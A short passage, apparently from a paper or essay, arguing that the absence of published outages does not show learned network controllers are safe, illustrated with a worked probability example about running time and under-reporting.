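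The absence of a published outage cannot establish that learned controllers are safe, because none of these studies gives the total running time or the share of failures that operators publish. Suppose, for illustration, that the controllers have run for a total of 30 years across several networks, and that outages occur independently at a constant rate. If they cause one outage every ten years on average, there is still a 5 per cent chance that none occurs in that time. If only one outage in ten becomes public, the controllers could cause one a year on average and there would be the same 5 per cent chance that none is published.
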